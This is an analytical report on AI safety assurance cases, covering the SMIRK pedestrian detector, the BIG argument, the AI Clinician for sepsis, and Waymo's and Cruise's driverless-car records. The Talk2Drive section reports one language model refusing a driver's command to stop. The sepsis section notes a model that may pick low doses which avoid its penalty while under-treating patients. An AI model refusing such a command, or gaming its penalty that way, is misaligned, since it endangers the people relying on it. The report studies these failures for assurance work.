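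The cage also caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres, where braking is most urgent. Of these, 2,546 were images of the construction worker. The cage had been trained on three adults in casual or business clothes, so it presumably rejected him as unfamiliar. Borg and colleagues report no separate miss rate for him at this distance, but their tables allow an estimate. Subtracting the counts for the other two pedestrians from the totals leaves about 2,600 misses in roughly 31,000 images, or about 8%, which is over the 7% limit. The overall miss rate is only 3.2% because the system missed the other two much less often. Another requirement is that the component must identify pedestrians whatever their appearance, and it is hard to see how SMIRK meets it.

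By design, once the cage has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it, whatever later images show. A single wrong rejection could therefore prevent SMIRK from braking for a pedestrian at all.

The false-detection figure does not measure ghost braking. A detection counts as correct only if the area shared by the model's box and the true box around the pedestrian is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. The cage rejected all the simple shapes, so the remaining 23 false detections were pedestrians whose boxes fitted badly. The car would have been right to brake for any of them in its path.

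The number of images also makes the tests look stronger than they are. The pedestrian images come from 1,848 short simulated scenes, and neighbouring images in a scene are almost identical. The 3/n rule from the triage example needs independent cases, and n is only 3 for testing how SMIRK copes with different people.

### The argument in Goal Structuring Notation

The team drew its argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which presents a safety case as a tree. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, defines the notation. A goal is a claim. A strategy explains how a goal breaks down into smaller goals, and a solution is the evidence at the bottom. Authors attach context, assumptions and justifications at the side. Slightly simplified, the branch for missed pedestrians reads as follows from the top:

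- Goal: the pedestrian component meets the safety requirements allocated to it. The context is the description of the system and its operating conditions. The assumption is that those requirements are correct.
- Strategy: argue separately about the component's development and its deployment.
- Goal: the model that the team developed meets the allocated requirements.
- Strategy: translate them into one requirement for each hazard.
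- Goal: the component identifies pedestrians who are less than four seconds away.
- Strategy: argue separately about performance and robustness.
- Goal: within 50 metres, it misses pedestrians in no more than 7% of images.
- Strategy: test the model. The justification is that methods of mathematical proof are less mature for networks this complex.
- Goal: the tests show that the model meets the limit. Two further goals sit beside this one, that the test images are sufficient and that the test platform represents the one on which the system will run.
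- Solution: the verification results, with a miss rate of 3.2%.

A critic can attack specific parts of an argument written this way. The construction worker is a problem for the robustness side of the tree, and the origin of the 7% figure is a problem for the step that translates requirements. The goal about the test platform holds only because SMIRK runs in the same simulator, so it would need new support if anyone put the system in a car. But the tree does not show how serious any of these problems is, and a solution looks the same whether the test passed easily or barely.

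### The detector in the car

In the last stage, the team claims that the requirements hold once the component is part of the whole system, and continue to hold in operation. The team ran 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions, such as a child and a fast car, appeared at least once. It ran another 13 with shapes, then repeated all 38 with small random changes. SMIRK started to brake at the first opportunity for every pedestrian and never braked for a shape. The slowest image took 52 milliseconds to process, about half the time allowed.

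Two of the first 25 scenarios still ended in a collision. In one, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before impact. In the other, the pedestrian was running towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second (58 km/h). It is not obvious why braking had so little effect there. Both scenarios count as passes because the test only required SMIRK to start braking.

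The argument about continued operation relies on the safety cage and a log of known errors, such as trouble with partly hidden pedestrians. When the cage rejects an object, SMIRK leaves the braking to the driver. This is normal for driver assistance, but no real driver took part in the tests. Some drivers might pay less attention because the car has emergency braking, as the nurses might with their triage tool.

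### What the case leaves out

Borg and colleagues argue that their evidence is sufficient for SMIRK's operating conditions, but warn that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. Rain, darkness, a second pedestrian or a passing lorry would take it outside those conditions. The case also excludes deliberate attacks. These limits are reasonable for a demonstration, and the paper still runs to more than 70 pages.

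There is less organisational evidence. A manufacturer would need to show who can approve an update, who receives reports of missed pedestrians and who can withdraw the system. SMIRK has a public record of changes to its code, but it has no customers and so no reports. The partners were also so worried about liability that the team largely removed traces of who had contributed what. Their reasons were understandable, but a buyer would want to see named people taking responsibility.

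AMLAS covers one component, so it was never meant to fill all these gaps. York's BIG argument also covers the wider system and its ethics. Developers of driverless cars for public roads also have to account for how their company behaves.

Still, SMIRK's openness is a strength. Outsiders can find the problem with the construction worker because the team published results for each type of pedestrian. They could not have found it from a certificate marked "all requirements met."

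### AMLAS since SMIRK

Paterson and colleagues' 2025 account puts more emphasis on what happens after deployment. They say engineers should monitor whether the component still meets its requirements and whether those requirements still make sense. They cite an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer, now in clinical trials and clinical use. After deployment, its developers found hazards they had not identified during design. In one, the tool correctly detected cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue, so the developers had to revisit the original hazard analysis. This supports the sceptic's objection to the first stage, but it also shows that a team can correct the analysis if it keeps monitoring the tool.

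Other teams have applied AMLAS to a tool that recommends sepsis treatment and to satellite detection of wildfires. Paterson and colleagues regard such studies as some evidence that the method is applicable, but they are still evaluating how well it works. They also list how to set precise safety thresholds as an open question.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extended AMLAS to systems that learn by trial and error. These systems have no fixed training set, so the data stage produces plans for training and testing instead. The paper's example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. In 500 random trials, it reached the goal 60.8% of the time and averaged 15.5 steps in unsafe zones. The verification team then ran 250 trials that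 started close to an obstacle. The success rate fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, so the vehicle failed both requirements and, under the method, the developers had to return to the data stage.

This shows why testers should look for difficult cases. Even the passing results were weak. With 500 trials, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so 60.8% does not establish that the true rate is above 60%. An average of 15.5 steps also does not rule out many missions that exceed 20.

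The method is harder to apply to large language models, which Paterson and colleagues note are not its main concern. A carmaker that buys access to a general-purpose model did not choose the training data and cannot inspect most development decisions, so it would struggle to supply the evidence for stages three and four. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) make a similar point in *What's Your Context* about established assurance methods in general, which depend on a specific context of use.

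The closest thing to a test is a study by the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, though it did not apply AMLAS. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) examined Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which a language model turns a driver's spoken commands into instructions for the car. They gave 30 commands to each of four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. One model refused an instruction to stop. Some replied in under 0.1 seconds, but others took many seconds, and a car at 70 km/h travels about 19 metres every second. The study was meant to show that such failures exist, so it does not estimate how common they are.

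The researchers also drew a safety argument in GSN and marked where it was incomplete. For example, they could not say how a safety monitor would work. They also found that any carmaker would first have to fine-tune the model thoroughly for the task. Newer papers, such as *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), offer more templates, for cars in which one model handles vision, language and control. A carmaker can use a template to work out what evidence it needs, but it still cannot get much of that evidence for a model that someone else trained.

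## The BIG argument: one case for ethics, system and model

SMIRK's safety case did not address who would benefit from the car and who would bear the risk. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, by Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York (2025), includes that question in the same argument as the technical questions.

BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case addresses safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness, and shows where they conflict. An integrated case connects the social, ethical and technical claims so readers can trace one to another. A grounded case follows long-established safety practice, which means defining the context of use first and doing more work where the risk is greater.

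Most parts of the BIG argument existed before it was given that name. The University of York's *The BIG Argument*, a web page for practitioners, lists three of the university's existing methods: PRAISE for the ethics, SACE for the system in its setting, and AMLAS for the machine-learning model.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) set out PRAISE, a template for an assurance case, in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*. Its top claim is that using the system is ethically acceptable, meaning that nobody the system affects could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. Somebody will object to almost any decision, so an objection counts as reasonable only if the person making it could defend it to others who also want a fair outcome.

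Porter and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary driverless taxi service:

1. The team lists the groups the service affects and what each one gains. For every benefit it needs evidence of how likely and how important the benefit is, and a plan to monitor it.
2. It does the same for risks, including loss of privacy and loss of work as well as injury.
3. It lists the ways the service limits people's control over their own lives. For example, can a pedestrian stop a taxi that is going wrong?
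4. It compares the three lists. No group may bear only risk, and a group that bears risk for very little benefit must get something in return. Human taxi drivers might get retraining.
5. It checks whether the service would deepen existing inequalities, for instance because disabled passengers cannot use it.
6. People from the affected groups, or representatives they trust, propose changes until everyone can accept the result. Porter and colleagues want an independent person in the room, such as an ethicist, so that the richest party does not simply win.

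One worry is that a large enough benefit could excuse almost any danger. PRAISE partly guards against this by allowing only "tolerable" risks into the comparison in step 4. But Porter and colleagues also accept that benefits can override a risk and make it justifiable. This weakens the safeguard, because benefits then help to decide which risks count as tolerable.

### One example from top to bottom

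SACE, the system-level method, starts with the environment in which the system will operate. Engineers identify hazardous situations there, decide how the system should behave in them, and turn those decisions into safety requirements for the design. Their safety argument must also cover what happens when parts fail or the system ends up outside its intended conditions. They then use AMLAS for the requirements that apply to the machine-learning model.

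Sepsis treatment, one of the examples in the BIG paper, shows how the layers connect. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. When it progresses to septic shock, over 40% of patients die in hospital (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020, *Artificial intelligence in health care*). Doctors give fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but still disagree about the right balance. Researchers at Imperial College London built the AI Clinician, a system that learned from past intensive care records to recommend doses of both.

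*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applies parts of AMLAS to it and provides the bottom row of the table below. The upper two rows illustrate what a full case would need.

| Layer | Claim | What the claim assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Patients benefit from the advice, and no group of them carries an unfair share of the risk. | Harmful treatment is rare when doctors use the tool. |
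| System | Doctors who use the tool rarely leave dangerously low blood pressure untreated. | The model seldom gives bad advice, and doctors usually notice when it does. |
| Model | The model recommends leaving low blood pressure untreated less often than doctors did in the past. | The old records resemble the patients on the ward, and the experts defined "untreated" sensibly. |

Each assumption becomes a requirement on the layer below, and evidence from that layer supports the claims above it. If the model gives bad advice more often than the system layer assumed, the ethical claim loses support too.

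Festor and colleagues defined four hazardous decisions, including giving no vasopressors and almost no fluids to a patient with low blood pressure, and giving the maximum dose of vasopressors to a patient whose blood pressure was already high. In about 984,000 recorded decision points, doctors made one of the four hazardous decisions 2.2% of the time, and the original model would have made about 6% fewer. The team then retrained the model with a penalty for each hazardous decision, which lowered its rate to 1.9%, or 12% fewer hazardous decisions than the doctors made.

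The low percentages make the model look a little safer than it was, because at most of these points no hazardous decision was possible. Adding up the situations where one was possible gives at most 158,000. The retrained model still chose a hazardous option about 19,000 times, or in at least roughly 12% of them. It also recommended low doses of vasopressors more often than before. Festor and colleagues think it may have been correcting untreated low blood pressure. That is plausible, but a low dose also avoids the penalty for giving none, even if it is too little for the patient.

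The study also contains an example of a conflict between layers. Doctors sometimes keep a patient's blood pressure high on purpose, for instance after a brain injury. The penalty trains the model to advise against strong drugs for patients whose pressure is high, so it could give worse advice for patients whose pressure is being kept high deliberately, while its overall score improves. This looks like progress at the model layer, but at the ethics layer it means that one group of patients carries a risk so that others can be safer. A hospital could exclude patients with brain injuries from the tool's use, but the system case would then need a new claim that staff reliably identify them.

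### General-purpose models

Habli and colleagues want the same systematic treatment for general-purpose models. They focus particularly on hazardous behaviour that emerges from the models' advanced capabilities and on the open-ended settings where companies deploy them.

The argument is harder to make for a general-purpose model at every layer. The AI Clinician chooses among 25 combinations of doses, so a team can write down the bad choices and penalise them. A language model can produce any text, which makes its bad outputs much harder to list. At the ethics layer, PRAISE requires a list of the people a system affects, and at the system layer, SACE requires a description of the place where it will operate. The maker of a general chatbot would struggle to supply either.

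The BIG argument seems more promising for systems whose use is already narrow. Ufonia's Dora is an automated assistant that telephones NHS patients, most often to check on them after cataract surgery. It relies partly on a pre-trained language model, but its calls have a fixed purpose and a hospital decides who receives them. The University of York says that BIG supports the safe deployment of frontier models, which is believable for a product like Dora but more of an aspiration for a general-purpose chatbot open to anyone.

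### Two other designs

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recommends assurance cases to organisations that have to explain how they built and governed an AI system. The ICO's *Annexe 5* starts with broad goals, such as fairness or safety, and works down through claims and arguments to evidence. One of its fairness claims is that the "target variables", meaning what a model learns to predict, do not reflect structural bias or discrimination. Suppose the triage tool's vendor trained its model to predict which patients doctors had admitted to intensive care. If doctors used to admit too few patients from some group, the model would learn to repeat that pattern.

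The guidance is clear about structure but accepts weak evidence. In its safety example, the claim is that a system is sufficiently robust, the argument is that the developers trained it on deliberately difficult inputs, and the evidence is that this training took place. A model can still fail after such training, so a sceptical reader would also want test results. Similarly, a record that someone checked the target variable does not show that the tool treats patients fairly. Unlike PRAISE, the annexe also has no procedure for settling a conflict between two goals.

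*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework for the US Department of Defense. Its top claim is that the system will achieve its purpose within its defined scope without introducing unacceptable risks. Developers first define the claims and plan how to support them. They then assess and improve the system until the relevant people accept the case. After fielding the system, they monitor it and reassess it at intervals and after major changes.

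Kapusta and colleagues leave the level of acceptable risk, the assessment methods and the division of responsibilities to each organisation. They concede that the process needs more detail before anyone can apply it, and they give no worked example. The framework covers legal and ethical requirements, but it has no step like PRAISE's for checking whether the people who bear the risks also get the benefits.

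### Whether one argument finds more conflicts

Kapusta and colleagues make the case for integration with a hypothetical robot. Security testers look for the usual software weaknesses, and a safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable. The robot passes both reviews, but neither group considers that an attacker could make it move dangerously by altering its sensor input. The story is believable, and something similar happened on the Nimrod, where the danger came from two parts that were each working as designed. But Kapusta and colleagues do not report a real case in which an integrated argument caught such a problem.

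In *Ethics in conversation*, Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023) applied PRAISE to Dora over four workshops and noticed a conflict between clinicians' control and the benefits of automation. Dora can call 80 patients at the same time, which is much of the reason to use it, but no clinician can listen to 80 calls at once and step in.

They also found that earlier work had considered the risks to patients, hospitals and the developer more thoroughly than those to clinicians. If Dora handled all the easy cases, clinicians would see only the hard ones and might burn out sooner, and trainees would lose routine practice. Clinicians might also take the blame for a system they never agreed to use. The workshops produced possible remedies, such as letting patients choose a human caller and making clear who is responsible when something goes wrong.

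These findings are useful, but the study cannot show that integration produced them. Nobody reviewed Dora by ordinary methods for comparison, and a long conversation with a few eye clinic staff might have turned up the same complaints. The participants were the paper's own authors, half of whom worked for Ufonia. Patients' representatives and a wider range of frontline clinicians were to join later workshops. The conflict over control also falls entirely within the ethics layer, so it is evidence for PRAISE but little evidence for the value of joining ethics to the system and model arguments.

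The sepsis example also both supports and weakens the argument for an integrated case. Festor and colleagues, who had doctors on the team, spotted the problem of patients who need high blood pressure while working only on the model, without an integrated case. Such a case could add an obligation for somebody to resolve the problem, because the ethical claim stays open until they do.

Integration also has a drawback that its advocates discuss less. Separate reviews are clumsy, but they bring in people who think differently. If a single team writes the whole argument, one mistaken belief can affect every layer, as the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" did. The American framework seems the better arrangement because it reduces this risk by keeping the existing safety, security and ethics reviews and feeding their results into one case.

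### Evidence for ethical claims

Some ethical claims are as easy to test as safety claims. Before the workshops, researchers had surveyed 170 patients about Dora, and the median score for whether they would recommend it was 9 out of 10. In another study, Dora identified 94% of the patients who needed further attention, as judged by an eye specialist who did not know its answers. The 95% confidence interval ran from 85% to 98%, so Dora might miss as many as 15 in every 100 such patients. This possible miss rate belongs in both the safety argument and the ethics layer's list of risks to patients.

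Other claims are harder because they raise questions that more data would not settle. Kaas and colleagues could establish that individual clinicians have little say over whether their hospital uses Dora, but not whether this limit on their autonomy is "undue", since hospitals impose many procedures on staff without asking each of them. They also had no common scale for weighing a patient's convenience against a trainee's lost practice.

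Safety cases contain judgements of this kind too. The SMIRK team could not have used a test to decide how many missed pedestrians are acceptable. But once safety engineers have agreed on a threshold, they can usually measure whether a system meets it. Many of the claims in PRAISE have no agreed threshold, and Porter and colleagues say that methods of measurement are not yet clearly defined. An ethics case should therefore record who made each judgement and who disagreed, rather than present agreement as a test result.

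### Whether anyone can review the whole case

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a later paper on frontier AI, Feakins, Habli and Morgan note that safety cases can become lengthy. SMIRK's took more than 70 pages for one component in a simulator. BIG makes them longer. For Dora, the workshops identified 11 kinds of benefit and 15 kinds of risk across four groups. Under the PRAISE template, each of these needs four supporting claims, about its kind, likelihood, importance and monitoring. The team needs five more claims for each of the two groups whose autonomy is at stake. By this rough count, the team needs 114 claims before it reaches the system or the model.

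Porter and colleagues ask whether the scope of a case could also extend to the people who mine the minerals for the hardware, the workers who label the training data, and future generations. They worry that leaving these groups out would be "wilful myopia". Their concern is reasonable, but a case that covers everyone might go largely unread, as the Nimrod's did.

York's notation helps by splitting the argument into modules, so that a doctor can check the clinical claims and an engineer can check the model. The ICO suggests a short summary for the people a decision affects, backed by a detailed version for experts and auditors. Both are sensible, but they bring back part of the problem that integration is supposed to solve. A reviewer who reads only one module will not see where it conflicts with another, so at least one person has to read the modules together.

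No published trial seems to have tested whether reviewers can do this with a complete BIG case, or whether such a case helps users make better decisions. The University of York introduced the method as the first of its kind in *Centre for Assuring Autonomy announces world-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* (2025), and calls it "sustainable, scalable and practical". The evidence so far consists of applications of its parts, mostly by people who helped develop them. A basic trial would not be expensive. Researchers could hide several conflicts in the documents for one system, give half the reviewers an integrated case and the other half separate reports, and count how many conflicts each group finds in a day.

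## Driverless cars: safety cases and company conduct

Unlike the earlier examples, driverless taxis have years of results on public roads. Waymo started in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and has since expanded to several other American cities. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran a rival service, mostly in San Francisco, until October 2023, when one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian along the road. Cruise lost its permit there largely because of what its staff did in the days after the crash.

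### What UL 4600 asks for

The American standards body UL first published UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, in 2020. Philip Koopman, the engineer who objected to exposing early users to more risk, led the original drafting. The standard requires a safety case for the product's intended use and environment.

The safety case has to cover the product's whole life, including its sensors and software, the people in and around the car, maintenance, and changes after launch. For each topic, the standard lists hazards and common mistakes that the people writing the case should consider. This partly answers Leveson's point that a forgotten hazard leaves no visible gap, because the list makes at least some omissions visible.

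An independent assessor then reviews the safety case. The assessor can work for the developer if the company protects their independence, so a developer can conform without an outside review.

The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each tied to a particular claim in the safety case. Suppose a case claims that the cars block an emergency vehicle less than once in a million miles. If the fleet exceeds that limit, the claim is false, and somebody has to change the cars or the case even if nobody has been hurt. On the Nimrod, an indicator that counted fuel leaks would have shown very quickly that the leak rate in the safety case was wrong.

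UL 4600 does not prescribe a design, a number of test miles or an acceptable level of risk. The developer must decide how much risk is acceptable, which is the hardest decision. Waymo (2025) still saw no industry consensus on how a company should show that it is ready to deploy.

### How Waymo decides that a release is ready

The top claim in Waymo's safety case is "absence of unreasonable risk". The phrase comes from car-safety standards, which call a risk unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context under society's moral norms. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) sorts the hazards by where they arise: in the vehicle and its equipment, in how the car drives, or in the service around it, such as maintenance and the remote staff who advise a car in an unusual situation. It also describes checks on whether the argument and evidence are credible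 and whether the company has put its stated methods into practice. The paper explains the method but does not present the safety case itself, so readers cannot search the case for problems as they can with SMIRK's.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from Waymo, lists twelve criteria the company uses to approve each new version of its software. One requires predicting how often the cars will crash, at each level of severity, and comparing this with human drivers. Another involves simulating conflicts that other road users start and comparing the software with a benchmark, such as a model of a sober, attentive driver. That is a higher standard than average human driving, which includes impaired and distracted driving.

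Other criteria cover traffic rules, pedestrians and cyclists, rare situations that could cause severe injuries, and cars that stop in awkward places. Several concern the company's own work, such as whether engineers have completed their hazard analyses and resolved known bugs.

Suppose Waymo wants its cars to drive in thicker fog. The process would go roughly like this:

1. The specialist responsible for each method recommends a target. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the targets, and a Safety Board approves them.
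2. The specialists evaluate the new release and report on how it did.
3. The steering committee considers the reports together and recommends a decision.
4. The Safety Board decides whether to launch and on what terms. It could allow the fog driving in one city only, limit the fleet's mileage, or start with a small part of the fleet.
5. Staff monitor the cars on the road, and the company can suspend some or all of the service.

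Setting the targets in advance makes it harder for managers who want to launch to lower them after seeing the results. The third step is a weaker safeguard. No formula combines the twelve results and no criterion has a formal veto, although Favarò and colleagues say that single events have blocked launches. They argue, reasonably, that nobody can yet add up such different risks into one number, but without a formula a great deal depends on the judgement of people who all work for Waymo. The paper also does not give the targets, so an outsider cannot tell how demanding they are.

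The safety case is separate from this process and is meant to document and challenge it. Certified safety experts who had not developed or run the process led the writing. The specialists then checked that the case described their methods correctly, and another internal reviewer looked for bias. The case is therefore better protected against confirmation bias than the Nimrod's was, though all these people have the same employer.

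### The audit of the safety case

Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme. The auditors reviewed the policies for writing claims, finding evidence and managing the case, and interviewed employees to check that the company applied them consistently. They concluded that the programme followed an industry consortium's guidance and satisfied ISO 15026-2, the international standard for the structure of assurance cases. TÜV SÜD also audited the remote assistance programme, with a site visit of several days.

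The audit is useful evidence about Waymo's process, because an outsider has confirmed that the company has a system for managing its safety case and that staff use it. But the audit did not decide whether the cars are safe, and the public account of it comes from Waymo. Haddon-Cave's complaint about auditors who check process more than substance also seems to apply.

### Waymo's crash record

The crash record is evidence about the cars themselves. Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers in the same areas, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has also published a study, *Rise of the machines*. For it, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the accounts of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported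 each one to the police. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because other companies do not publish enough mileage data.

| Crashes compared | Analysis by | Driverless miles | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 271.3 million | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Any reported injury | Waymo | 271.3 million | about 180 | about 1,020 | 82% (79–85%) |
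| Serious enough to report to police | Teoh and colleagues | about 50 million | 64 | about 200 | 68% (60–75%) |

Waymo's page gives the percentages and the number of crashes avoided. The counts and intervals in the first two rows follow from those figures, assuming the human rate is exact.

The top row is based on only three crashes. Waymo includes a crash only if a police report confirms the serious injury, and lists the severity as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. But even three more serious-injury crashes would only lower the reduction from 95% to 90%. The second row depends more on an assumption, because Waymo raises the human figure to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%.

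The choice of human benchmark matters more than the statistical margins. For San Francisco, Waymo's page gives a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues give 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from Waymo's adjustment for where its cars drive, since crowded districts have more crashes and Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area. The adjustment is reasonable, but it means Waymo's 90% reduction in San Francisco depends on a model as well as on crash counts. Teoh and colleagues' figures still show a reduction of about 76% in injury crashes there.

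Waymo's injury figures are also lower because nearly half of its vehicles in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are down by 82% too.

The improvement varies a lot between types of crash. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a journal article on the first 56.7 million miles, found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with an interval of 87% to 99%. Rear-end collisions have fallen much less and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most of the rear-end collisions that Teoh and colleagues examined, the other vehicle ran into the Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, a method that requires no mileage data from the companies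 but cannot show how often the cars crash. Its results are similar.

Deaths are still too rare for a firm conclusion. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in roughly six over the distance Waymo has driven. Waymo's number would have to be one or zero for the difference to be statistically significant. The company says it has not driven far enough to report deaths separately.

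### Whether a low crash rate is enough

The argument for judging driverless cars by their crash rates is that people want fewer crashes, and a company with an excellent safety case and a terrible crash record would still be dangerous. Demanding more proof can also do harm by delaying the cars' introduction. Waymo cites a RAND modelling study, which found that introducing cars slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

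Koopman does not think a good average is enough. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023), he and the law professor William Widen argue that total harm can fall while some risk moves to vulnerable people, such as pedestrians. They also object that an average can excuse negligent driving, whereas a human driver who runs a red light cannot escape blame by pointing to years without an accident.

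On the first point, Waymo's record is reassuring so far, with 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists. The second point is stronger. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The company said nobody had been hurt, but few parents would have accepted that as a reason to leave the problem alone. A safety performance indicator for illegal passes could have caught the problem, which an injury rate would have missed.

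The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Waymo's page leaves the question of whether its cars are "safe enough" to the company's approval process and safety case, not to crash data alone. Teoh and colleagues also say that a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a deployment safe, noting that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers.

A more practical problem with crash rates is that they arrive late. Waymo's figures combine many versions of its software and cover only surface streets. They cannot show whether next month's release will cope with thicker fog, and the public would already have taken the risk by the time crash data could show this. Someone therefore has to argue before the release that it is safe, and the crash record can later show whether that argument was sound. Waymo's results so far are good evidence that its process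 has worked on the roads where the company has used it.

### The Cruise collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car also hit the pedestrian. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet, according to the investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator.

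The technical failure came after the impact. Cruise said that its car could not have avoided hitting the pedestrian, but that the software then mistook the collision for a side impact and pulled forward. Pulling over after a minor crash is often sensible because it clears the road, but it is very dangerous if someone is under the car. The software therefore needed a reliable way to rule that out before moving. A safety case should identify this sort of hazard, since it comes from a normally safe action in the wrong circumstances.

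The governance failure began the next day. By that morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, including some of the staff who were about to brief officials. Cruise met the mayor's office, the state Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, planning to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly, and nobody from Cruise told them what it showed. Cruise gave the media a version that stopped just before its car hit the woman.

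The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency, and it suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October. In its defence, Cruise could point out that NHTSA had received the full video within hours of their meeting, and that Cruise staff had discussed the dragging with the city's police, fire and transport departments. But companies should tell regulators the most important fact about a crash, rather than leave them to notice it in a video.

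Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Its lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. They found that Cruise's leaders were fixated on correcting news reports that blamed their car, rather than the Nissan, for the original collision. The leaders stressed the Nissan's role in their disclosures and left out the dragging. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports that the company kept giving the media and the public an incomplete account even as more facts emerged.

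The investigators concluded that Cruise had not set out to deceive regulators but that its first disclosures were inadequate, according to Fortune (2024). They blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, a lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a basic misunderstanding of the company's duty to be open. They called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", as quoted in EV InFocus' *Cruise criticism sounds warning to AV industry*. Luu, who summarised the report at length, thought that Cruise had behaved normally for a technology company and had probably been more open than most large ones. If so, other AI developers could easily make the same mistake.

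The finding about intent calls for some caution because the law firm was investigating its own clients and its lawyers did not interview any of the regulators. They also could not determine for certain which video Cruise had shown the DMV. They did not assess the safety of the cars or the company's safety processes, which they left to engineering experts.

The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating Cruise (Fortune, 2024). In November 2024, Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. A month later, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business.

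Cruise issued a recall to correct the software. Its managers' behaviour was harder to correct and did more damage to the company's standing with regulators. A crash rate would have shown almost nothing of that behaviour, because the whole episode counts as one serious injury.

Crash rates depend on honest reporting. Waymo's crash counts come mainly from its own reports to NHTSA, and the mileage comes from Waymo too, even in the insurance institute's study. There is no sign that Waymo's figures are false, and NHTSA can investigate inconsistencies. But anyone who relies on the crash data also relies on the company's governance, which is a good reason to assess both.

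### Whether the law requires a safety case

American federal law has traditionally relied on carmakers to certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, while NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls. In 2021, Waymo told the US government that regulation of driverless cars should begin with manufacturers certifying their own detailed safety cases. In January 2025, NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which independent assessors would review companies' safety cases and safety management. States can also control access to their roads through permits, as California did when it suspended Cruise.

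Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government will authorise self-driving vehicles in advance and hold a named company responsible for how they drive. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, recommended in 2022 that developers submit a safety case. The Act leaves the detailed requirements for authorisation to regulations. As of 2025, the government aimed to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

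Two parts of the Act are directly relevant to the experience of Waymo and Cruise. The Act's safety principles must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. That standard is higher than the average in Waymo's crash comparison and closer to the sober, attentive driver in Waymo's simulations. The Act also makes it a crime for a company responsible for the cars to give the authorities false safety information or withhold information they require.

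## Carnegie Mellon's assurance reviews of two AI tools

Most AI systems do work such as sorting documents or ranking applications inside an organisation, and often nobody outside the project looks at them. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed a method for outsiders to review such systems and tried it on two tools (*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, 2026). One tagged business documents in a large private firm, and the other was meant to help a public agency allocate housing.

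### Assurance and audit

Kim and colleagues call their method assurance and distinguish it from auditing in three ways. An audit examines a system's outcomes, while assurance also examines the process that produced them. Assurance can happen at any point in a project, whereas audits usually happen after deployment. Assurance is also more constructive because it helps developers fix problems, while auditing is more punitive because it focuses on finding what is wrong. A drawback of helping developers is that assessors may later have to judge their own advice.

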